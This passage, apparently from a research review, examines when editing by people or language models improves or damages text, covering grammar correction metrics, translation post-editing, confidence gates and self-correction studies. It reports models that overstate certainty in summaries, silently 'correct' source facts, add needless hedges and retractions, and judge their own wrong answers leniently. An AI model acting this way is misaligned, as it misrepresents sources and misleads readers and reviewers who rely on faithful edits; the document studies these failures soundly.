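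The claim about human correction is plausible as an average, and the g-AMIE results support it more directly than most of the experiments do, but this doesn't mean that every kind of supervision does harm. In most of these experiments, a person remade the whole decision. None of the studies tested a doctor who approved nearly everything and intervened only for, say, a dangerous drug interaction. Such a doctor would have far fewer chances to spoil a good answer, and an average accuracy score could miss most of the doctor's value because it counts a fatal mistake the same as a trivial one.

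Professional bodies reject the essay's conclusion. The American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making", and the American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI assists the doctor. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports on a new AMA framework under which human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology remain the doctor's job. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

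Whyte may be right about that, but the point doesn't address the essay's claim about accuracy. A doctor can be essential to a patient's care and still make an AI's diagnosis worse by editing it. The AMA also represents doctors, whose work is at stake, so its position deserves the same scrutiny as the Khoslas'.

Other doctors have taken the claim more seriously. Prasad, a physician and commentator, calls it "absolutely possible" and describes a fierce reaction from colleagues. For now, it would be hard to act on, because insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician, according to epocrates, and the law assumes that a human is supervising. Many doctors will therefore keep signing off on AI-written text whether or not their edits improve it.

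The most substantial reply, made by Ranji in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that a better diagnosis or a more complete note doesn't always mean a healthier patient. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI assistant improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The same objection applies to the evidence against human editors. The g-AMIE raters judged the quality of diagnoses for actors playing patients, so their ratings can't show whether a doctor's edits would have left real patients better or worse off.

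## Grammar, translation and the loss of nuance

Most prose can be written well in more than one way, which is partly why physicians can disagree when they rate the same clinical note. A clumsy sentence has many acceptable corrections and a foreign-language sentence has many acceptable translations, so anyone measuring the damage an editor does first has to decide which changes were needed.

### Over-correction in grammar

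In grammar correction, over-correction means changing text that is already grammatical, usually to make it read more smoothly. Researchers measure it by comparing an editor's changes with those of a human expert. Precision is the share of the editor's changes that match one of the expert's, so over-correction lowers it. Recall is the share of the expert's changes that the editor also made, so missed errors lower it.

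Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, give the example of a learner's sentence that begins "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The expert changed "a doubt" to "doubt", "system" to "systems" and "has" to "have". An editor that makes only the first change has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. The F0.5 score combines the two:

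F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

F0.5 here is 5/7, or about 0.71. F1, an older score that weights precision and recall equally, would be only 0.5. Ng and colleagues chose F0.5 for a contest between 13 teams because they considered a wrong correction worse than a missed one. They thought users would accept a grammar checker only if its corrections were highly accurate.

The emphasis on precision is easier to see in counts. If the editor makes C of the expert's corrections, misses M of them and makes W other changes, then

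F0.5 = 5C / (5C + M + 4W)

Each unmatched change adds four times as much to the denominator as each missed error. This resembles setting the weight λ above 1, except that an editor that leaves the text alone has C = 0 and scores zero, however good the text was. An editor that gets one correction right and makes a hundred needless changes would score higher. F0.5 is therefore useful for ranking editors, but it doesn't show whether any of them improved the text.

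Experts can also reasonably disagree about what needs correcting. Two native speakers independently corrected the 50 essays in the 2014 test. One marked 2,397 errors and the other 3,331, so a change that one considers necessary may be over-correction by the other's standard.

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested three open-weight language models on several sets of text. The table shows the models' results on CWEB-G, a set of English text with few errors. The counts are per 100 errors in the answer key and are calculated from the published precision and recall.

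| Editor | Errors corrected | Other changes | Precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 249 | 19.8% | 0.229 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with voting | 33 | 54 | 37.9% | 0.369 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64 | 153 | 29.4% | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2-9B with voting | 52 | 76 | 40.8% | 0.427 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 95 | 36.0% | 0.385 |
| Qwen3-8B with voting | 47 | 65 | 42.0% | 0.429 |
| GECToR | 28 | 22 | 56.1% | 0.469 |

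Without voting, Llama made about four other changes for every error it corrected. Its precision was much higher, at 52.3%, on a set with more errors, so editing clean text seems to pose the same problem as editing a strong author's work.

GECToR, an older kind of system with only 0.4 billion parameters, had the best score in the table. Its developers trained it for grammar correction, and it labels each word with an edit instead of rewriting the sentence. It corrected the fewest errors, but it was the only editor with more than half of its changes matching the key.

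The voting method needs no extra training. The model writes eight corrected versions of a sentence, and a program lists the edits each version makes to the original. It then applies only the edits that appear in at least a set number of versions. The idea is that a real grammatical error has few possible corrections, so the same edit tends to appear in many versions, while stylistic edits vary.

In one example, a learner had written "when the semester start". Llama corrected "start" to "starts", but it also contracted "can not", changed "travelling" to the American spelling and added unrelated text at the end. When an edit needed seven votes out of eight, only "starts" remained. The answer key had one more correction, changing "get away from the sunshine" to "get over the sunshine". That arguably changes the meaning, so it's not clear that Llama was wrong to leave the phrase alone.

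Agreement is only a rough guide to whether an edit is right. On CWEB-G, all three models scored best when only unanimous edits were kept, yet only about 40% of those edits matched the key. Some of the rest were probably acceptable alternatives, but a model can also make the same needless change every time. Voting was also less useful where the text needed heavy correction. On JFLEG, a set that allows changes for fluency, voting lowered Qwen's F0.5 from 0.725 to 0.706, and on a set of German texts it lowered the scores of all three models tested.

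### Machine translations that were hard to improve

Automatic post-editing applies the same idea to machine translation, using a program to revise the output of a translation system that it can't change. WMT, a yearly series of translation contests, introduced a post-editing task in 2015. According to *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019), the organisers compare every entry with a "do-nothing" baseline, which returns the translations unedited.

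The main measure is the translation edit rate (TER), the number of changes needed to turn a translation into a human-corrected version, divided by the length of that version. A lower TER is better. A second measure, BLEU, is higher when a translation shares more words and phrases with the human version. In 2015, the unedited translations had a TER of 22.9%, or roughly 23 changes for every 100 words. They serve as a baseline that F0.5 lacks, since an editor that does more harm than good scores worse than one that does nothing.

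The 2018 contest shows how much the quality of the draft matters. It included translations from an older statistical system and from a neural network. *MS-UEdin Submission to the WMT2018 APE Shared Task* (2018) describes one team's entries for both. The team's editor raised BLEU by almost 10 points on the statistical translations. On the neural ones, it came within 0.04 TER of the winner, but the team described all the entries' results as weak.

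The team suspected that nobody would have beaten the baseline if as much work had gone into the neural translation system as into the editors. It had noticed obvious faults in that system that would have been easy to fix. It also suggested that post-editing could be coming to an end for strong neural systems translating familiar kinds of text.

A year later, another team's best editor raised BLEU by only 0.46, which was not a significant gain. *UdS Submission for the WMT 19 Automatic Post-Editing Task* (2019) attributes this to the high quality of the original translations, which meant that few training examples contained real corrections. So better drafts may have hurt this editor by leaving it fewer errors to repair and fewer corrections to learn from. But the team also suspected that its artificial training data didn't resemble real translations closely enough.

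The scoring in these contests may also favour leaving the translation unchanged. The human correctors started from the same machine translation and probably kept most of what was already good. An editor that replaces a correct phrase with an equally good one departs from the human version and loses points. This penalty is fair if the aim is to change as little as possible, but a worse score doesn't always indicate a worse translation.

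WMT (2025) gave the editors more help by supplying quality scores and marked errors, partly to identify which segments needed correction. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that minimal editing remained difficult even with this information. One WMT (2026) task is to detect segments without errors, which a system could then leave unedited.

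### How a claim loses its limits

An edit can leave every sentence grammatical and still change what the author claimed. Suppose a doctor writes:

*In patients over 70 with high blood pressure, the drug may reduce the risk of stroke when taken daily, except in those with kidney disease.*

An editor asked for something shorter writes:

*The drug reduces the risk of stroke.*

The editor has invented nothing, but each omission makes the claim broader or firmer.

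| What the editor removed | What a reader could now wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| "may" | Researchers have established the effect |
| "in patients over 70 with high blood pressure" | A healthy 40-year-old would benefit |
| "when taken daily" | Occasional use is enough |
| "except in those with kidney disease" | Patients with kidney disease would benefit too |

A shorter sentence could have kept the main limits, such as "The drug may reduce stroke risk in some older patients." How much detail the sentence needs depends on the reader, so the edit can't be compared with a single correct version.

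In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, used the present tense for a result or recommended an action. Overall, the odds of finding such a conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves.

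Of 100 medical abstracts, 80 had no generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of those 80 gained one when a model summarised them with three prompts.

| Model | Plain request | Step-by-step prompt | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

The third prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, and it made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of something more when they try not to, but didn't test that explanation.

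They also compared some of the models with experts who summarised the same 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a summary containing such conclusions were almost five times as high for the models as for the experts. These experts write for other doctors, so the models might compare better with press officers or journalists.

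Some of the changes are serious. One study found that two specific doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for that group, without the doses, the comparison or the time limit. Other changes are slight, such as replacing "was associated" with "is associated", but the evaluation of the summaries counted them the same way. It also didn't check whether the broader claims were true, so its figures measure how often models broadened a conclusion, not how often they made it false.

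A follow-up suggests that even small changes in wording can affect readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a general claim, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Laypeople judged the general claims more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist who approves a model's phrase "statins reduce the risk" may therefore not realise how broadly a patient will read it.

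### From "possibly" to "is"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewriting changes the certainty of a claim. Five models rewrote 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each rewrite or its original was more certain, without being told which was the original. In one case, a report listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding on a chest scan, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause.

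When the models paraphrased the scientific findings, certainty changed in 38% to 64% of cases, compared with 24% to 38% for radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 more often lowered it in the radiology sentences. Rewriting a finding as newspaper copy changed certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. By the same measure, 24% of human-written news versions differed in certainty from the original finding, so journalistic style probably explains only part of the models' changes.

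Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in radiology. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty reduced the share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so averaging them would make the problem look almost solved.

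A common technical remedy, setting a model's temperature to zero to make its wording less random, is also doubtful. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend it, and in their tests it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found that it made changes of certainty more common in all five of their models. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so developers would have to test the setting on their own task.

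These habits may already be affecting published science. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8% less common in abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into wide use. The fall is consistent with models removing hedges, but writing style in a fast-moving field could also have changed for other reasons.

### Damage by capable editors

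Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model changed 46% and the smallest 44%, although the largest raised certainty less often.

Knowing more can lead an editor to make unwanted changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, studied models that silently correct a source when asked to summarise or rephrase it. They call this harmful factuality hallucination, because the output is true but misrepresents the source. If a student writes that Confucius was an American philosopher of the Civil War period, a summary that calls him Chinese hides the mistake from the teacher.

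They planted wrong names in 1,000 Wikipedia passages, then checked whether each model kept the wrong name or restored the right one. Many outputs, especially summaries, contained neither name. The table excludes those and gives the share of the rest in which only the right name appeared, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Summarising | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 3% |
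| Llama-3.2-3B | 13% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 8% |
| o1 | 25% | 1% |

Within the Llama and GPT-4o families, larger models restored the right name more often. But of the two reasoning models, the smaller o4-mini intervened more than o1. In summaries, models restored the right name for only 2% to 8% of all planted errors, including those where the summary omitted the name.

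The kind of error also mattered. For the results in the table, a program chose each wrong name by adding random noise to the numerical representation of the right one and taking the nearest word. This may have produced some odd substitutions that were easy to spot. When GPT-4o chose more plausible replacements, it restored only about 10% of the names in its own summaries, and Llama-3.2-1B restored 5%. Model size still had an effect, but a much smaller one.

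Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the information in the text roughly halved the rate. Some users would want the correction and others would not, so an editor could leave the name as it is and point out the likely mistake.

The newest models can also err in the opposite direction, by making claims too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, softened 38% of the claims in the paragraphs and retracted another 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

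Two doctoral students checked 58 claims from a version of the test in which GPT-6 Astra had to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. One unnecessary change cast doubt on a claim that some summaries simplify more than others, although the paper's own readability scores confirmed it. The model was given only one paragraph, which didn't include those scores.

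The retractions were mostly reasonable, but the extra qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 qualifications from three models and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information. None of the models added them when the prompt asked only for polishing, but a request for scientific accuracy was enough to trigger them, even when the prompt didn't mention reviewers. In the 2025 study of summaries, by contrast, a request for accuracy made most models' claims broader. Developers can't assume that asking for accuracy will have the same effect on every model.

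### What automatic judges miss

In DELEGATE-52, a program could compare an edited recipe with the original ingredient by ingredient. Hedges and limits are harder to grade. Belem and colleagues tested older automatic measures of certainty on texts whose certainty they had varied. The measures, which score each text separately, gave uniformly high scores that differed little between moderately certain and very certain texts.

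Comparing the two versions directly worked better. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts agreed with the average human judgment more closely than a typical person's did. But people agreed with each other only weakly (a score of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so many readers wouldn't notice some of the changes the model reported.

Some automatic measures of grammar score a corrected sentence without an answer key, and they agree with human ratings more closely than edit-matching scores do. However, Goto and colleagues point out that nobody has established how these measures respond to over-correction. A smoother rewrite could well score higher even if the original had no errors.

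A judge also needs the right material to compare with the edit. If it checks a summary against general knowledge, it will approve the corrected fact about Confucius, because it would have to read the student's essay to see the problem. Liao and colleagues found that even a list of a paper's methods and results may not be enough. They had a model use such lists to judge whether the papers' claims were overstated. Two people checked 12 of the claims it flagged as overstated and disagreed with it on all 12.

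Automatic reviewers may give damaged text higher scores. Two models scored paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had revised to satisfy a reviewer higher than ones it had only polished. When another model removed just the added qualifications from revisions by four models, the average overall score fell by 0.82 on a ten-point scale. Some of that drop may be due to useful content lost in the trimming.

Four people read GPT-6 Astra's two kinds of revision without knowing how they differed. They found the reviewer-oriented paragraphs harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain, although they answered every comprehension question correctly for both. Four readers are too few to be conclusive, but a developer who trained an editor on the automatic scores alone could reward qualifications that readers don't need.

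## Deciding when not to edit

The break-even formula applies to a whole batch, so a developer can use it only to choose between editing every answer and editing none. But even a very good author gives some answers that are quite likely to be wrong. An editor that would do more harm than good by editing every answer may still help if it edits only those.

### A threshold for one answer

Let q be the probability that a particular answer is wrong. An edit then repairs it with probability qr and spoils it with probability (1 − q)h. If one spoiled answer costs as much as λ repairs are worth, editing pays only when

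qr > (1 − q)λh

Collecting the terms in q gives

q > λh / (r + λh)

This threshold is one minus the break-even accuracy. With Llama-3.1-70B's rates on BoolQ (h = 5.4%, r = 35%), the threshold is about 13% at λ = 1 and 44% at λ = 5. At λ = 5, the model should leave an answer alone even if there is a 40% chance that it's wrong.

Suppose an author gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a signal flags 100 answers as doubtful, 35 of them wrong. Editing all 1,000 answers at Llama's rates would repair about 18 and spoil about 51. Editing only the doubtful ones would repair about 12 and spoil about 4. At λ = 5, however, editing nothing would be better, because the 35% error rate among the doubtful answers is below the threshold.

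The example assumes that the editor's rates are the same for doubtful answers as for the rest, which is probably too optimistic. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-4B's confidence in its first answer distinguished the correct answers it kept when a user disputed them from those it abandoned, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. (AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) If models are more likely to abandon correct answers when they are less confident in them, the harm rate will be highest among the answers that a gate sends for editing. With a harm rate of 20% and a recovery rate of 25% on the 100 doubtful answers, editing them would correct about 9 and damage 13. A developer should therefore measure both rates on the answers that the gate sends for editing.

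### The reject option

The threshold is closely related to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers, programs that assign a label to each case. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) describe it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a classifier should decline to answer when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for declining. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether the classifier's confidence is 88% or 96%. A gate likewise only has to determine which side of the threshold an answer is on.

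An editor declines by returning the answer unchanged. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining, but an editor's penalty varies because leaving a wrong answer unchanged gives up a chance to correct it. The decision still depends on a single threshold.

A selective classifier is one that can decline to answer. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is its average loss on those cases. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) built an image classifier that declined about 40% of images. For the rest, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from its top five guesses no more than 2% of the time.

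An editor's coverage is the share of answers it edits, and its risk is the share of those that it spoils. An editor can achieve low risk by editing almost nothing, so developers should also report coverage and the number of wrong answers the editor corrects.

Franc and colleagues proved that a classifier should answer when its expected loss is below some cutoff, whether the goal is to minimise total loss, answer as many cases as possible within a limit on risk, or minimise risk at a given coverage. This helps a developer who can't put a number on λ but can say how many spoiled answers would be tolerable.

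All of this depends on good probability estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are badly wrong.

### Gates and acceptance rules

A gate runs before the edit, so it can use only the question, the original answer and signals such as the author's confidence. If it blocks an edit, the system doesn't have to generate a revision. An acceptance rule runs after the edit and can compare the two versions, so it can reject a bad edit even when the original answer needed editing. Zhang notes that such a rule doesn't save the same computation, because the system has already generated the revision.

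Some systems combine a low-compute gate that blocks most edits with an acceptance rule that checks the rest. But the rule's reliability depends on the judgment used to apply it. If a weaker editor chooses between the original answer and its own edit, whatever led it to write a wrong answer will often lead it to prefer that answer too.

### Whose confidence to use

The obvious signal for whether to edit an answer is the confidence of the model that wrote it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 27B, which answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. The model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, and the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer did about as well, at 0.76.

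When the researchers showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct, it approved 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. Editing only the rejected answers would miss most of the errors, but about 84% of the rejected answers would be wrong. If the same rates held for a model that was right 95% of the time, about 46% of the rejected answers would be wrong, just above the 44% threshold at λ = 5.

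Models are also worse at catching errors in their own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general, the study found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

A weaker editor avoids that problem, but its confidence is usually a worse guide to whether a stronger author's answer is correct. Weak critics tend to work out their own answer and compare, so a critic's high confidence may only reflect confidence in its own wrong answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares an author's uncertainty with signals from a second model reading its answer. The table shows three pairs of small models, and the last column gives the better of two signals from the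 second model.

| Author (accuracy) | Second model (accuracy) | AUROC, author's uncertainty | AUROC, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (39%) | Mistral-7B (66%) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-7B (59%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B (66%) | Llama-3-8B (67%) | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The second model was the better guide when it was much more accurate than the author, but not when the two were close in accuracy. None of these second models was weaker than the author, but if the trend continues, a weaker editor would be an even worse guide.

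A somewhat better checker may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues used models to filter out wrong mathematics solutions, GPT-4o had little advantage over the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B on solutions written by a strong model, because both missed most of the errors.

Models also differ greatly in how often they flag text for editing. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) had seven models check 4,031 English-to-German translations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already corrected. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 5.1% of them for another edit, and Sonnet itself flagged 31.8%. A developer who changes the model that decides whether to edit therefore has to reset the threshold for editing.

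Another approach is to have the author answer several times and to edit only when the answers disagree. This works without access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes more compute, and a model can make the same mistake every time. Bilal and colleagues grouped solutions to competition problems by similarity and found about 1.2 distinct lines of reasoning in two attempts but only about 2.5 in 32.

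Agreement between different models can also mislead. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, chose among seven models' translations of 3,277 documents. When they chose by automatic score, a language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, such as Russian instead of Kazakh. When they instead kept whichever of the three top-scoring candidates was most like the other two, the detector still flagged 87, partly because several candidates were in the same wrong language and so resembled one another.

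### Finding an error is not the same as fixing it

A gate that reliably found wrong answers could still pass along errors that the editor can't fix. In the Gemma experiment, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would notice an error, but not whether its new answer would be right. About 28% to 40% of its changes succeeded, whether or not it had said the original answer was wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues also tried to predict which changes to wrong answers would correct them. Confidence and the other outward signals together did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48). A predictor that read the model's internal activity just after its first answer reached 0.61, which is better than chance but still weak, and a company that rents a model over the internet can't see this activity. Gemma was answering short factual questions without reasoning, so success may be more predictable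 on other tasks.

A good gate should therefore estimate the chances that this editor will repair or damage each answer. Both chances depend on the editor as well as the model that wrote the answer.

### Testing gates on 29 models

Zhang's September 2026 study of self-correction tested gates of this kind. The gates were programs trained on examples labelled by whether revision had helped or harmed the answer. They used only information available once the model had given its first answer, such as its confidence, the answer's length and whether software could read the answer. The table compares never revising, always revising and revising only when the gate allowed it.

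| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

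The gate turned a large loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B, but for Qwen3-Coder-30B it prevented revisions that would have added 27.6 points. A developer who compared the second model's gated results only with its unrevised answers would see no harm and might not notice the missed improvement.

Gates had little effect on the accuracy of the strongest authors. Ten models with published gate results started above 88% on BoolQ, and for nine of them the gate changed accuracy by less than half a point. For five of the ten, it avoided generating more than 90% of the revision text. These gates were useful mainly because they prevented editing. For Yi-1.5-34B, for example, always revising would have lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

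Zhang tested only λ = 1, which gives a spoiled answer the same weight as a repair. Qwen2.5-7B's gate allowed 276 repairs and 106 spoiled answers, so it would do more harm than good at λ above 2.6. Llama-3.1-8B's gate would look better at a higher λ. Compared with always revising, it lost 12 repairs but prevented 20 spoiled answers, which is a small gain at λ = 1 and a large one at λ = 5. These comparisons are approximate because Zhang couldn't confirm that the counts came from matching runs.

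Zhang also had a program choose one of the three policies for each model and test. The chosen policy did worse than never revising in 10 of 82 cases, compared with 39 for always revising. The program mostly chose gates on BoolQ, but its choices on the other two tests were more mixed.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records don't show which settings produced each result, or whether the examples used to tune each gate were separate from those used to test it. If the two sets overlapped, the gates would look better than they are. The smallest differences, such as Llama-3.1-8B's 0.6 points, also lack margins of error.

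It's also unclear what the gates had learned. On GSM8K, simple rules based on the format of the first answer raised accuracy by a median of 0.6 points, compared with 0.1 for the full gates. On Corr2Cause, the figures were 1.1 and 0.3. The comparisons cover different sets of models, but they suggest that some gates worked by catching unreadable answers rather than doubtful reasoning.

### Keeping the answer by default

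A simpler safeguard is to make the editor choose between KEEP and CHANGE, with KEEP as the default. For arithmetic, Zhang told models to act as "a verifier, not a fresh solver" and to keep the previous answer unless they could identify a concrete contradiction. If a reply was unclear, the software kept the original.

With OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K, this rule prevented the second pass from damaging any correct answers, but also from fixing any wrong ones. The model output KEEP 869 times, and the software kept another 432 answers by default. There were 533 correct answers and 786 wrong ones both before and after the pass.

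The default was more useful for Qwen2.5-32B, whose attempts to change an answer failed in 664 cases. Accuracy was 0% when Zhang scored the model's proposed answers directly, and 37.1% with the rule in place, slightly below the original 37.9%. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, chose CHANGE 731 times and gained 25.5 points. Depending on the model, then, the same kind of rule can block all changes or very few. It protects against unclear replies and needless changes, but not against wrong changes that a model makes confidently.

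### Voting over several revisions

Bilal and colleagues found that individual revisions were unreliable, but that a vote among eight revised solutions removed many of the isolated mistakes.

The gain was much smaller for a stronger model. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6% with the method and 79.0% with a vote among eight unrevised solutions, whereas the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B nearly doubled its score. The method also takes a lot of computation. Four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting eight solutions take 104 calls to the model, counting the first attempts. Bilal and colleagues didn't compare the method with a vote among unrevised solutions that used the same amount of computation, so some of the benefit may come from the extra computation alone.

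Voting among revisions makes occasional mistakes rarer but frequent ones more common. Suppose an editor revises the same correct answer nine times. If each revision has an independent 20% chance of spoiling it, most of the nine will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If the chance is 70%, most will be wrong about 90% of the time. When a weaker editor can't solve a question, it is often more likely than not to spoil a correct answer. Requiring near-unanimous agreement before replacing the original would help, as it did for single edits in grammar correction, but an editor that always makes the same mistake would still replace the correct answer.

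### Tests and proof checkers

For programs, an editing system can run tests on both versions and accept the edit only if it passes more tests than the original and fails none that the original passed. GPT-5.5's edits to Claude Opus 4.7's programs reduced the number that worked from 106 to 96. Using the benchmark's own tests to choose which edits to accept would have raised it to 109.

A developer's tests are rarely that complete, and they can easily miss an edit like the one to the lock-screen code. Running both versions on many generated inputs can reveal a change in behaviour even when no test covers it. This comparison doesn't show which version is right, but an unexpected difference is a good reason to keep the original until someone has checked it.

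A proof checker is stricter, because it can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean and reject any edit that breaks it. The main danger is that the editor changes the theorem, since a valid proof of an easier statement would still pass. The software must therefore keep the statement fixed. Most mathematical answers aren't written formally, and translating them can introduce errors.

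A checker may also need information that is unavailable in practice. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* describes a Sudoku experiment in which a program judged each move against the puzzle's known solution. Without the solution, a program could check only for rule violations, and a half-finished grid can contain a wrong number without breaking any rule.

The same tests can also determine whether to edit an answer at all. An original that passes a reliable and complete check doesn't need editing for correctness, while one that fails is already wrong, so editing it risks little.

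### Quality gates in translation

Quality estimation scores a translation without comparing it to a human version, so a system can use the score to decide which translations to redo. In *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device*, Farooq and Kanojia (2026) tested this with a small English-to-Spanish system on 1,012 sentences. When a translation scored below a threshold, the system chose a second one from ten candidates, based on its similarity to the others.

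| Threshold | Sentences sent for correction | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.1% | +0.01 |
| 0.80 | 1.3% | +0.01 |
| 0.85 | 22.7% | +0.31 |
| 0.90 | 86.2% | +0.67 |

A small change in the threshold took the system from correcting very few sentences to correcting nearly all of them. Farooq and Kanojia conclude that the score works well as a gate, but their best result came from correcting nearly every sentence, and they didn't test correcting all of them. The gain per corrected sentence was higher at 0.85 than at 0.90, which is some evidence that the gate picked out sentences that needed help.

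Farooq and Kanojia found no significant improvement when they used the same score to choose a replacement from the ten candidates. The score could apparently separate poor translations from good ones but not rank several similar ones, which an acceptance rule often has to do.

Kanojia and colleagues combined a gate with an acceptance rule. GPT-5.5 first edited all 3,277 selected translations, which raised their average error score from 4.07 to 4.52 (lower is better), even though the prompt asked for minimal edits. The final system considered an edited version only if the selected translation was in the wrong language or among the worst 5% for its language pair. In the second case, the edited version also had to score at least as well as the original. The system used 29 edited documents. About 160 translations were in the worst 5%, so the acceptance rule must have rejected most of those edits.

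The rise in the error score may exaggerate the damage. The researchers had chosen the originals partly for their good scores on the same measure, so almost any rewrite would tend to score worse. The measure is also unreliable. On the previous year's translations, its ranking of two versions matched that of human judges only 58.3% of the time. If a gate and an acceptance rule both use it, they will share its mistakes.

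### Smaller edits and suggestions

Restricting how much text an editor can change also reduces the damage it can do. In the ledger example, copying only five of the other entries instead of all 399 would cut the chance of a new error from 33% to 0.5%.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a system that edits translations only if they score below 98%. A model scores each translation and marks the faulty passages, and another step changes only those passages. The scores of 54.9% of the edited translations improved, and 48.5% then passed. The number with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170. These improvements are large by the model's own scoring, but the figures don't show how many of the remaining 45.1% got worse.

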